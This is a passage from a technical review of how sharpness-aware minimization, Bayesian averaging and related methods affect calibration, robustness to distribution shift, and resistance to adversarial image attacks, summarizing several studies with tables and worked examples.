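SAM lowers both sharpness and ECE, so one may cause the other. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked both quantities throughout training instead of comparing finished networks. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers, including Muon, which rescales the components of each update to similar sizes so that steep directions do not dominate.

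They measured sharpness with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that combines how strongly the weights move the logits with how strongly the loss curves as the logits move. On the training data, sharpness and ECE started low, rose as training approached the edge of stability, and later fell together. The table gives the correlation between sharpness and ECE over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates:

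| Optimiser | ECE on training data | ECE on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Two curves that rise and fall over the same period can correlate even if neither causes the other. Morosini and colleagues explain the pattern with a common cause, the margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. As the margin grows, the probability given to the other classes shrinks, and so does the curvature of the loss. With two classes, a margin of 3 gives the correct class a probability p of 0.953, and the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p) = 0.045. At a margin of 6, the probability is 0.998 and the curvature is 0.0025.

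They make this precise for a network that classifies all its training examples correctly. Every bin then has an accuracy of 1, so the training ECE is simply one minus the average confidence. If Q is the average of e^(−m) over the training examples and K is the number of classes, then

Q/K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q, and sharpness ≤ 2C²(K − 1)Q,

where C limits how strongly the weights can move the logits. Together these give sharpness ≤ 2C²K(K − 1) × ECE. High sharpness therefore implies a high training ECE, provided C stays moderate. The reverse does not follow, so the theorem gives no guarantee that a flat network is calibrated. It is also loose, since for ten classes the upper limit on ECE is 90 times the lower one.

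For test data, only an upper bound holds: ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q, where Q is now averaged over the test distribution. Each wrong answer has a margin of zero or less, which makes its term in that average at least 1, so Q is at least the error rate. With ten classes and an error rate above 11%, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible ECE. Morosini and colleagues don't claim that their bounds are tight.

One experiment tested whether flatness itself improves calibration by comparing SAM, which seeks flat regions, with Muon and BulkSGD, which suppress movement in steep directions. BulkSGD removes the gradient's components along the top one, three or five eigenvectors of the Hessian. SAM had lower sharpness than ordinary training, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level and fell more slowly. Muon and BulkSGD had much lower ECE peaks, although BulkSGD's sharpness sometimes rose into the thousands.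 Flatness therefore does not explain why a network is calibrated on its training data.

But calibration on the training data is a poor goal. Once a network gets every training example right, a training ECE of zero means complete confidence in every answer, which is exactly what makes it overconfident on new data. The results for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 show this clearly. The last column is for CalMO, a training loss that Morosini and colleagues designed to improve calibration on new data:

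| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Training ECE | Test ECE | Test ECE with CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 75.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

With ordinary cross-entropy, SAM has the highest training ECE and by far the lowest test ECE. It classified all the training images correctly with an average confidence of about 0.994, whereas the average confidence with stochastic gradient descent was almost 1. This supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that SAM keeps confidence down, although their inequality doesn't establish it. The comparison somewhat favours SAM, because every optimiser took 10,000 steps but SAM uses two gradients per step. The accuracies are also well below those Shen and colleagues reached with a 20-layer ResNet on the same dataset.

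CalMO perturbs inputs, not weights. It adds one penalty when a small adversarial change to the image changes the prediction, and another when the margin changes quickly with the input. It raised training ECE and lowered test ECE with every optimiser. The improvement on test data was large with Muon, but with SAM it was smaller than the spread between runs. Focal loss and label smoothing also hold confidence down, but adding either to SAM raised test ECE, to 8.9% with focal loss and 6.7% with label smoothing. This is probably because they make a network that is already nearly calibrated underconfident.

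### Calibrated networks at sharper minima

Other results contradict the idea that flatter networks are better calibrated. In *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024) found that none of the flatness measures they examined correlated positively with calibration. Calibrated networks were typically at sharper minima than the baselines.

A later, larger study, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), trained ResNets, vision transformers and VGGs (an older kind of convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It compared weight decay, data augmentation and SAM against plain training. For each of ten random seeds, every method used the same initial weights and data order. The regularised networks, including some trained with SAM, often had sharper minima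 than the plain ones, as well as better accuracy and calibration.

Tan and colleagues report the opposite for SAM, finding a positive correlation between sharpness and calibration error. In a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ordinary training gave a largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, of about 632 and an ECE of 13.03%. SAM gave 178 and 1.27%, and CSAM gave 148 and 1.08%. But focal loss gave 497 and 1.85%, and label smoothing gave 584 and 2.31%. These last two methods removed most of the calibration error but left most of the sharpness, so a network does not need to be nearly as flat as SAM's to be well calibrated.

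The two sides measure different things. Rescaling the weights can change the largest eigenvalue without changing the function, so Mason-Williams and colleagues relied mainly on two measures designed to avoid this problem. One is the Fisher–Rao norm, which they compute from the product of the weights and the gradient of the loss. The other is Relative Flatness, which combines the size of the weights in the final layer with the curvature there.

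Both measures still depend on how confidently the network fits its training data. As the two-class example showed, a very large margin makes the loss almost flat and the gradient almost zero. A plain network that has become completely confident about every training image can therefore appear flat while being overconfident on new ones. Weight decay, augmentation and SAM all tend to keep a network from becoming that confident, which would leave it both sharper by these measures and better calibrated. This would explain the contrary results even if sharpness itself is not beneficial. Comparing networks with the same average confidence on their training data would show whether curvature has a separate effect.

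## Does calibration hold when the data shift?

SAM usually lowers calibration error on familiar data, and so does averaging over weight samples. The argument that these gains should survive a distribution shift has four premises:

1. A change in the inputs affects a network as a change in its weights would.
2. That weight change is one of those that training guards against.
3. Training keeps the loss low for all of those changes.
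4. A low loss means that confidence matches accuracy.

If all four held, weight perturbation would produce calibrated robustness. Each holds only in part, so direct measurements on shifted data are stronger evidence than this argument.

### Imitating a corrupted image with a weight change

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, make the case for treating input changes as weight changes. If a neuron computes wᵀx and a corruption adds ε to its input, then

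wᵀ(x + ε) = (w ∘ ξ)ᵀx, with ξ = 1 + ε/x,

where ∘ and the division work entry by entry. Take w = (3, 1), x = (2, 4) and ε = (1, −1). The corrupted input gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 12. Multiplying the weights by ξ = (1.5, 0.75) and keeping the clean input gives 4.5 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 12 as well.

The identity fails where an input is zero, as with a black pixel, because scaling that input's weight has no effect. The multiplier also depends on the image, so one weight change can't generally reproduce a corruption across a whole dataset. For x = (4, 4), for example, the same ε requires ξ = (1.25, 0.75).

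Trinh and colleagues' theorem does cover a whole training set S. For a corruption g, it states that some multiplier ξ_g and some constant C_g > 0 satisfy

L(θ; g(S)) ≤ L(θ ∘ ξ_g; S) + ½C_g‖θ‖².

The proof assumes that the corruption moves each image by a bounded distance, that the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the input, and that the network is a plain stack of layers without normalisation or attention. The size of the constant C_g matters more than these assumptions, because for any one network with nonzero weights, a large enough C_g makes the inequality true without any perturbation. The theorem is therefore informative only if C_g is small.

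Some shifts change how common a disease is but not what its X-rays look like. Suppose half the patients in a training set have the disease, and a network correctly gives a certain X-ray an 80% probability of showing it. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the correct probability for the same X-ray is 31%, because the odds fall from 4 to 4/9. The network would still give 80%, however well it tolerates changes to its weights.

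### Random multipliers and corrupted images

Trinh and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called DAMP (data augmentation via multiplicative perturbations). It splits each batch into groups, draws a multiplier for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 1, and computes each group's gradient at the multiplied weights. It then averages the gradients and updates the original weights. DAMP takes almost the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

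They also show that ASAM, the variant of SAM that scales each weight's perturbation to its size, approximates training against the worst case of the perturbations that DAMP applies at random. Comparing DAMP with ASAM is therefore a fairly direct way to compare random and adversarial perturbations. The table gives errors for a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with basic augmentation. Each run took about 41 hours. The last column averages the error over nine test sets, including sketches, cartoons, two sets of synthetic corruptions and one set of adversarial images.

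| Method | Epochs | Clean error | ImageNet-C error | Average over nine shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 200 | 28.74% | 66.90% | 79.63% |
| DAMP | 200 | 23.75% | 55.58% | 72.15% |
| SAM | 100 | 23.91% | 55.56% | 73.42% |
| ASAM | 100 | 24.01% | 55.13% | 72.55% |

Random and worst-case perturbations do about equally well when given the same running time. These are single runs, so the differences among the last three rows mean little. The gain over dropout is large, but the clean error also fell by almost five points, so better training may explain the gain.

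Results from a 50-layer ResNet are clearer evidence that DAMP helps specifically under shift. DAMP's clean error was 23.8%, slightly worse than dropout's 23.6%, but its error on ImageNet-C was 58.6%, compared with 61.7% for dropout. On ImageNet-C, SAM had an error of 60.2% and ASAM 58.9%, both with twice the computation.

Strong data augmentation removes most of DAMP's advantage over dropout. When Trinh and colleagues trained the small transformer with two modern augmentation methods, average error over the nine sets was 60.72% with DAMP and 62.38% with dropout. The gap was 1.7 points, down from 7.5 with basic augmentation. Augmentation and weight noise seem to provide much of the same protection.

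Two other experiments bear on whether the multipliers act like corruptions. On corrupted images, additive Gaussian weight noise did only slightly better than ordinary training and worse than multiplicative noise. This fits the identity above, but multiplicative noise also has the advantage of adapting to the scale of each layer. Training on one corruption helped most with that corruption and sometimes hurt performance on other images. On CIFAR-100, training on zoom-blurred images beat DAMP on average but raised the error on clean and brightened images.

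These results support the link between input changes and weight changes, but they all concern errors. A network can make fewer errors and still be badly overconfident in its wrong predictions.

### Whether training covers the right weight changes

A weight change that imitates a corruption must also be one that training has covered. For a fully connected first layer with matrix W, the smallest change to W that imitates an input change δ for one image x has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

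Suppose W has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR image, and a total length of 5, and let δ be 30% as long as x. If δ is random noise, the required weight change is typically about 0.03, which is inside SAM's usual radius of 0.05. If δ lies in a direction that W stretches by a factor of 2, the required weight change is 0.6, twelve times the radius. A smooth change to the image, such as fog or blur, could easily fall in a direction the network is sensitive to.

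Even when the change is small enough, each image needs its own weight change, while SAM protects the average loss of a batch against a shared one. Losses are never negative, so the loss on a single image can be as high as the batch size times the average. With 128 images and an average loss of 0.05 under the worst shared change, one image's loss could be 6.4 under a change of the same length. SAM with a separate perturbation for each example would solve this problem, but it takes far more computation.

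Random noise is spread thinly over many directions in weight space. With 10 million weights and a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, the noise has a length of about 316, but its component along any chosen direction is typically only 0.1. Training will therefore almost never sample a weight change close to the one that imitates fog.

To bridge this gap, Trinh and colleagues assume that a network that resists easily simulated corruptions will also resist others. They cite earlier work in which training on images with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on several other corruptions, and their own results suggest the same. The assumption is reasonable for image corruptions, but it has to be tested for each new kind of shift.

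### Low loss on training data and low loss elsewhere

SAM only approximately minimizes the worst-case loss near its weights, and only on the training images. A modern network can have almost no training loss and still make many errors on new photographs, corrupted or not. Evidence is divided on whether a flat training loss reliably predicts accuracy on shifted data.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studied several sharpness measures that adjust for the scale of the weights, mostly in transformers. In several settings, sharper networks had lower error on shifted data. Mason-Williams and colleagues later found that regularised networks often have sharper minima and better calibration than unregularised ones.

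By contrast, when Marusic and colleagues used fewer weight samples in variational training, sharpness fell and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images rose. But the number of samples also changes the gradient noise, which may affect accuracy in some other way, so the result doesn't show that flatness alone explains the improvement.

### Lower loss with worse calibration

The last premise fails even in a simple case. Suppose one binary predictor always gives its answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 95% of the time, while another always gives a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time.

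| Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95% | 0.531 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.562 | 0 |

The predictor with the lower loss is much worse calibrated. Of its loss of 0.532, 0.199 is unavoidable because it is right only 95% of the time, and 0.333 comes from stating the wrong confidence. The other predictor's loss of 0.562 comes entirely from its lower accuracy.

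The same thing happens in practice. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining an accuracy objective with a calibration objective. On tissue slides from a new hospital in Camelyon17, a standard method called PCGrad had an accuracy of 88.68%, an NLL of 0.291 and an ECE of 3.38%. The paper's own method had an accuracy of 87.37%, an NLL of 0.309 and an ECE of 1.14%. PCGrad was better on accuracy and NLL, but its ECE was about three times as high.

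A sufficiently low loss does guarantee calibration. For a given confidence, the NLL is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual accuracy and that confidence, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) turns this into

ECE ≤ √(NLL/2).

The bound guarantees an ECE below 0.05 only if the NLL on the shifted data is below 0.005. Losses under serious shift are far higher. If a network classifies only 37% of corrupted images correctly, each error adds a loss of at least log 2, because the correct class has a probability of at most ½ when the network predicts another class. The NLL is then at least 0.44, so the bound cannot guarantee an ECE below 0.47.

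### Measurements on corrupted photographs

The most direct evidence for SAM comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested ImageNet networks on three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, averaged over five severities:

| Network and training | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 36.89%, 7.97% | 35.81%, 4.23% | 24.99%, 17.29% |
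| ResNet-50, SAM | 37.45%, 4.91% | 36.35%, 3.74% | 27.85%, 6.92% |
| Transformer, 32-pixel patches, ordinary | 33.53%, 14.73% | 32.87%, 12.28% | 26.48%, 19.57% |
| Transformer, 32-pixel patches, SAM | 37.95%, 3.35% | 36.09%, 6.27% | 33.36%, 7.89% |
| Transformer, 16-pixel patches, ordinary | 37.40%, 14.14% | 35.54%, 12.27% | 24.26%, 18.63% |
| Transformer, 16-pixel patches, SAM | 43.36%, 2.92% | 39.15%, 3.58% | 28.93%, 5.02% |

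SAM lowers ECE in all nine comparisons, often by more than half, and CSAM, a variant of SAM, lowers it further in every case. SAM's benefit varies with the corruption. For ResNet-50, its advantage over ordinary training was 1.87 percentage points on clean images, 10.37 under impulse noise and 0.49 under defocus blur.

These networks stay roughly calibrated on corrupted images but lose much of their accuracy. ResNet-50 trained with SAM classifies 77% of clean images correctly but only 28% to 37% of corrupted ones, barely more than with ordinary training. Its confidence falls roughly in line with its accuracy.

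Tan and colleagues give temperature-scaled results only for clean images. This omission matters because a temperature fitted on clean data removed most of SAM's advantage there. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest how much such a temperature might do under shift. They trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and measured ECE on shifted data before and after scaling:

| Shifted data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling |
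|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.05% | 23.51% | 17.16% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.44% | 41.21% | 13.31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.27% | 25.83% | 36.23% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 86.83% | 12.23% | 6.18% |
| iWildCam (new camera traps) | 77.51% | 14.99% | 3.61% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.31% | 41.94% | 5.70% |

Temperature scaling removed about 86% of the calibration error on FMoW but made calibration worse on Tiny-ImageNet-C, so it could account for much of SAM's benefit on ImageNet-C or none of it. Results on the three natural shifts also need care, because WILDS supplies validation data from sources outside the training set, and a temperature fitted on that data already reflects a shift.

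In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues used ensembles as a baseline. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured ECE on clean images only. A single network had an ECE of 5.76% with ordinary training and 3.24% with SAM. An ensemble of five networks had an ECE of 1.84% with ordinary training and 1.09% with SAM. The comparison between the ordinary ensemble and the single SAM network is unequal, because the ensemble needs five training runs and SAM needs the equivalent of two. The SAM ensemble's lower ECE shows that SAM and ensembling can be combined.

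On shifted images, that experiment measured only how well the networks separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is a different property from calibration. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the separation score was 62.3 with ordinary training and 63.3 with SAM, but each score had a spread of more than four points, so this is weak evidence of any difference.

Marusic and colleagues compared ordinary training with the variational method that has no prior penalty. They report significantly better accuracy, NLL and ECE with the variational method on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs of a pretrained 34-layer ResNet. Their description of the main comparison mentions consistent gains only for accuracy and NLL, so the ECE result may be less uniform. They did not compare the method with temperature scaling, SAM or an ensemble.

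### When Bayesian averaging is too uncertain

A theorem by Marusic and colleagues gives a better reason to hope for calibration from Bayesian methods than the argument from low loss. It applies to linear regression with noiseless data. If the true weights are drawn from the distribution at which variational training starts, then at every step of exact training the expected squared error of the mean prediction equals the variance of the predictions. This holds for any test input, however far from the training data.

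In the earlier two-weight example, the predictions for the unfamiliar input (0, 1) kept a standard deviation of 1. If the true second weight was drawn from the starting distribution, the mean prediction is typically off by about 1, so the stated uncertainty is right.

The guarantee under shift depends on how well the starting distribution describes the true weight. If the true weight were drawn from a distribution three times as wide as the starting one, the method would understate its errors by a factor of three, and if the true weight were zero, the method would be needlessly uncertain.

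Needless uncertainty about weights can be damaging. Suppose 36 pixels at the edge of every training image are black, with value 0. The weights attached to these pixels don't affect the network's output on the training images, so the posterior for each weight is the same as its prior, say a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Ordinary training with weight decay would instead shrink these weights to zero.

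Now a corruption sets all 36 pixels to 1. The network with zero weights is unaffected, so if the rest of the image puts the right class ahead by 3 logits, the network's confidence stays at 0.95. In the Bayesian network, the 36 random weights add noise with a standard deviation of 6 to the logit difference, and the averaged confidence falls to about 0.68. If both networks are still right 95% of the time, the Bayesian one is now underconfident by 0.27.

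Accuracy can suffer as well. In this example, a single weight sample would pick the wrong class 31% of the time, so an average over a few samples would sometimes be wrong. In a deep network, random weights in the first layer disturb the output of every later layer, and even a full average may not remove the resulting errors.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues found that networks that closely approximate the Bayesian posterior could do well on familiar images but much worse than ordinarily trained networks on corrupted ones. A better approximation to the posterior doesn't help, because the prior causes the problem. They proposed priors that let the weights vary little in directions where the training inputs don't vary.

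The more recent variational results are compatible with this warning. The method that Marusic and colleagues tested also keeps its initial noise wherever the training data provide no information, but it still did better than ordinary training on corrupted CIFAR images. CIFAR photographs probably have few pixels that never change, and the noise the method keeps is small if the initial noise was small. A dataset with uninformative borders, such as centred medical scans, would be a harder test.

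### Natural shifts, ensembles and pretraining

The broadest evidence on natural shifts comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight image tasks. The shifts included new scanners, staining methods, populations and locations, and class proportions also changed in four of the tasks. The study did not test SAM or Bayesian training, but its results provide a baseline for judging both.

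Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whether or not the data shifted. Ensembling also improved calibration in both cases, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested three training methods that discourage overconfidence: label smoothing, focal loss and an explicit reward for entropy. Combining label smoothing with the entropy reward gave the best calibration under shift when the outputs were not corrected after training. With a correction such as temperature scaling, these training methods were no longer needed. If SAM works mainly by raising entropy, as Tan and colleagues propose, it may also be unnecessary for calibration once the outputs are corrected. This remains a conjecture, because part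 of SAM's advantage on clean images remained after temperature scaling.

For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the data used for the correction. Textures belong to none of the classes, so these images presumably lower the fitted confidence. Lower confidence helps when a shift has made the network overconfident, but it makes the network underconfident on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues did find that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration when there was no shift.

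For ensembles, the best procedure was instead to correct each member before averaging and to leave out the unrelated images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree, so lowering it further is likely to make the ensemble underconfident.

Earlier studies had disagreed about ensembles, and some had found them no better calibrated than their members. Roschewitz and colleagues cite Seligmann and colleagues (2023), who evaluated Bayesian methods on WILDS, and report that they found ensembles more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method. A variational method that needs 32 or 64 forward passes for each prediction should therefore be compared with an ensemble as well as with a single ordinary network.

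### Rival methods

Some newer methods target calibration directly. Frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR), by Zhang and colleagues, is based on the idea that shifts mostly alter fine textures, which networks rely on too much. During training, FGR removes fine detail from some images with a filter like the one in JPEG compression. This makes the network underconfident on clean images, so FGR adds a second step.

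It computes the gradient g of the main loss on all the images and the gradient c of a calibration loss on the unfiltered ones. If the two conflict, meaning that g·c is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·c/‖c‖²)c.

For g = (2, 1) and c = (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The update no longer moves against c, so to first order it doesn't increase the calibration loss. The guarantee applies only to the training images, so the effect on new images has to be measured.

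In an ablation, the filter provided most of the benefit under shift, and the gradient correction kept calibration error low on clean data. With the filter alone, ECE was 11.54% on CIFAR-10 and 9.78% on CIFAR-10-C. With the correction alone, it was 2.24% and 18.60%. With both, it was 0.65% and 6.78%. FGR adds about 18% to training time, compared with about 100% for SAM.

The comparison with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several distortions of each image, suggests that good results on synthetic shifts may not carry over to real ones. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reached 82.49% accuracy and an ECE of 8.51% after temperature scaling, both better than FGR's 75.12% and 9.90%. On Camelyon17, AugMix had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, at 70.99%, and an ECE of 16.99%. Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.36% for FGR on the same dataset.

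FGR doesn't always preserve accuracy under shift. With a small pretrained vision transformer on Camelyon17, FGR lowered ECE from 16.27% to 10.14%, but accuracy at the new hospital fell from 82.37% to 75.99%. With another transformer, Swin-Tiny, FGR lowered ECE from 15.96% to 8.21% and raised accuracy from 82.73% to 91.46%.

Pretraining may matter more than any of these methods. The small transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with plain cross-entropy, reached 90.19% accuracy and an ECE of 5.47% on CIFAR-10-C. The DenseNet that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch with FGR had 75.12% accuracy and an ECE of 9.02%. The architectures also differ, but the gap is consistent with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding about foundation models.

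*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from examples in which calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. One was a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, where calibration error was lowest around epoch 60 of 200. Another was Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, during fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

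EUA-Cal saves the early model, then trains with the usual loss plus two penalties. The first is a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the early model's predictions. The second keeps predictions close to targets derived from the early model's internal features. To compute these targets, EUA-Cal compares each example's features with the average for every class and turns the similarities into probabilities. An example near the border between two classes therefore gets a less confident target than one near the centre of a class.

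They report that EUA-Cal outperformed earlier calibration methods, including CSAM, on image classification and on four sets of multiple-choice questions, for which they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and two similar language models. Success on several question sets is evidence about distribution shift only when the model is fine-tuned on one set and tested on another. Anchoring preserves the uncertainty a model had about its training examples, but that uncertainty may not extend to new kinds of questions.

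### What a fair comparison requires

The studies with the most relevant evidence each leave out something that a direct comparison of SAM and variational training would need:

| Study | Methods compared | Shifted data | Main measures under shift | Temperature scaling under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Dropout, DAMP, SAM, ASAM | Corruptions, drawings and other difficult images | Error | No |
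| Tan and colleagues | Ordinary training, SAM, CSAM | Three ImageNet-C corruptions | Accuracy, ECE | No |
| Marusic and colleagues | Ordinary and variational training | Corrupted CIFAR | Accuracy, NLL, ECE | No |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | Losses, corrections, ensembles, foundation models | Eight natural-shift tasks | Calibration | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | FGR, losses, augmentation | Corruptions and natural shifts | Accuracy, ECE | Yes |

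None of them compares SAM with variational training under natural shift. A fair test would give each method the same amount of training computation. One SAM run takes as much computation as one ordinary or DAMP run with twice as many epochs, or as training two ordinary networks for an ensemble. Trinh and colleagues matched running time in this way, and the extra epochs improved DAMP's results considerably.

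Comparisons should control computation at test time separately from computation in training. SAM uses one forward pass for each prediction, an ensemble of five networks uses five, and a variationally trained network may use 32 or more. One comparison should give each method a single pass, using the mean weights for the variational network. A second should give each method five passes, using five SAM networks, five ordinary networks, or five weight samples from the variational network. This would also separate the effect of how a network was trained from the effect of averaging predictions.

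Every method should start from the same pretrained weights and get the same number of trials to choose its settings, without using the shifted test data. SAM's radius and a variational method's initial noise both strongly affect confidence, so tuning either on the shifted test data would amount to recalibrating on it. Researchers who want to tune for shift can use data from a separate shift, such as data from a hospital in neither the training set nor the test set.

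The study should report each result with and without a temperature fitted on ordinary held-out data. Besides ECE, it should report accuracy, NLL and whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. The last is needed because SAM with a large radius and Bayesian averaging with a wide prior can both make a network underconfident.

Including enough runs and enough shifts is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If ECE varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, each method needs about 32 runs for a one-point difference between methods to equal two standard errors. More runs don't make up for having too few shifts. Camelyon17 has thousands of test images but only one test hospital, so a win there is evidence from only one new hospital. A convincing study would need many hospitals, cameras or regions, and would treat each as a single observation.

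## Attacks on inputs and changes to stored weights

An attacker makes a very small change to an image, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, whereas fog makes a large change that nobody chooses. The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. SAM and Bayesian methods don't use attacked images, so any protection they give has to come through the weights.

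### When a weight change can stand in for an attack

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, explain the link with the one-layer argument already used for corrupted images. In a layer that computes Wx, changing W can shift the output just as changing x does, so a network that tolerates one change should also tolerate the other. Matching the effect of an input change δ on one image requires a weight change of size ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

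For a CIFAR image with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, ‖x‖ is about 28 if a typical value is 0.5. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255, the usual limit in tests, has length 1.7. If W doubles that length, the matching weight change has size 3.5/28, or about 0.13. This is more than SAM's usual radius of 0.05 but much less than 0.4, so SAM with a radius that large ought to resist standard attacks easily.

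In practice it doesn't, for at least three reasons. As with corruptions, each image needs its own weight change, but SAM shares one across a batch. SAM also spreads its perturbation over all the layers, so the first layer gets only part of it. Finally, most image networks are convolutional. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights but produces about 1,000 outputs as it slides across a CIFAR image, so changing the filter can't reproduce most of the changes an attacker can make to those outputs.

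Zhang and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier with one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and many weak ones. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. The best weight for the strong feature, relative to a weak one, is

ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2η).

An attacker who can move every feature by a small ε can't change the sign of the strong feature, but can cut the mean of the weak features to η − ε. Adversarial training therefore replaces η with η − ε in the formula. SAM multiplies the original weight by about 1 + ⅔ρ².

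With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the best weight is 11. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles it to 22, while SAM raises it by 0.2% with ρ = 0.05 and by about 11% with ρ = 0.4. Both methods shift the classifier towards the feature that is harder to attack, but the theory gives little reason to expect a large effect from SAM.

### What SAM gains against attacks

The measured gains are larger than that. Zhang and colleagues tested 18-layer ResNets with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that needs no tuning. The table gives accuracy when the total length of the change to an image is at most 32/255 (about 0.125). SAM's radius is 0.4, and the limits in the first column are those used in adversarial training.

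| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, limit 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial, limit 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial, limit 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 57.4% | 2.5% |
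| TinyImageNet, SAM | 57.9% | 10.3% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial, limit 128/255 | 41.6% | 32.8% |

SAM improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy. The paper's headline comparison for CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, overstates the gain because the 3.4% comes from a network trained with Adam, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent reaches 11.4%. The exact size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because two tables give 47.8% and 57.8% for what appears to be the same SAM setting, ρ = 0.3.

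SAM also made a small language model for classifying film reviews more resistant to word-substitution attacks. One attack succeeded 17.1% of the time against the model trained with SAM and 22.7% against the model trained normally. A stronger attack succeeded 74.5% of the time against the SAM model and 84.1% against the normal one.

However, the attacks on images were very weak. An earlier version of this work, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), varied the limit on how much an attack could change each pixel value in CIFAR-100 images. At a limit of 1/255, accuracy was 13.6% with ordinary training and 28.3% with SAM. At 2/255, it was 1.7% with ordinary training and 6.5% with SAM, compared with 50.6% for adversarial training at that limit. SAM's accuracy would probably be close to zero at the usual limit of 8/255.

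Both papers propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. SAM takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, while the adversarial training they used takes roughly ten times as much. But on CIFAR-100, adversarial training with the mildest limit in the table lost only 2.2 points of clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was more than twice SAM's. SAM makes sense as a defence only for someone who can't accept that loss or the extra computation.

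### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, use weight perturbation to improve adversarial training instead of replacing it. Their method, AWP, solves

min over θ of max over v of (1/n) Σ max over δ_i of ℓ(θ + v; x_i + δ_i, y_i).

Each image x_i has its own change δ_i, while all the images share the weight change v. Within each layer, v can be at most γ times as long as the layer's weights, with γ usually 0.005 or 0.01. One update has four steps:

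1. Attack each image in the batch with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image uphill in loss and returns it to the allowed range after each step.
2. Take one uphill step in the weights, using the average loss on the attacked images.
3. Compute the gradient at the perturbed weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient.

Steps 2 to 4 are essentially SAM applied to attacked images. Adversarial training already needs about eleven forward and backward passes per update, so one more adds little training time. Wu and colleagues measured an increase of about 8%.

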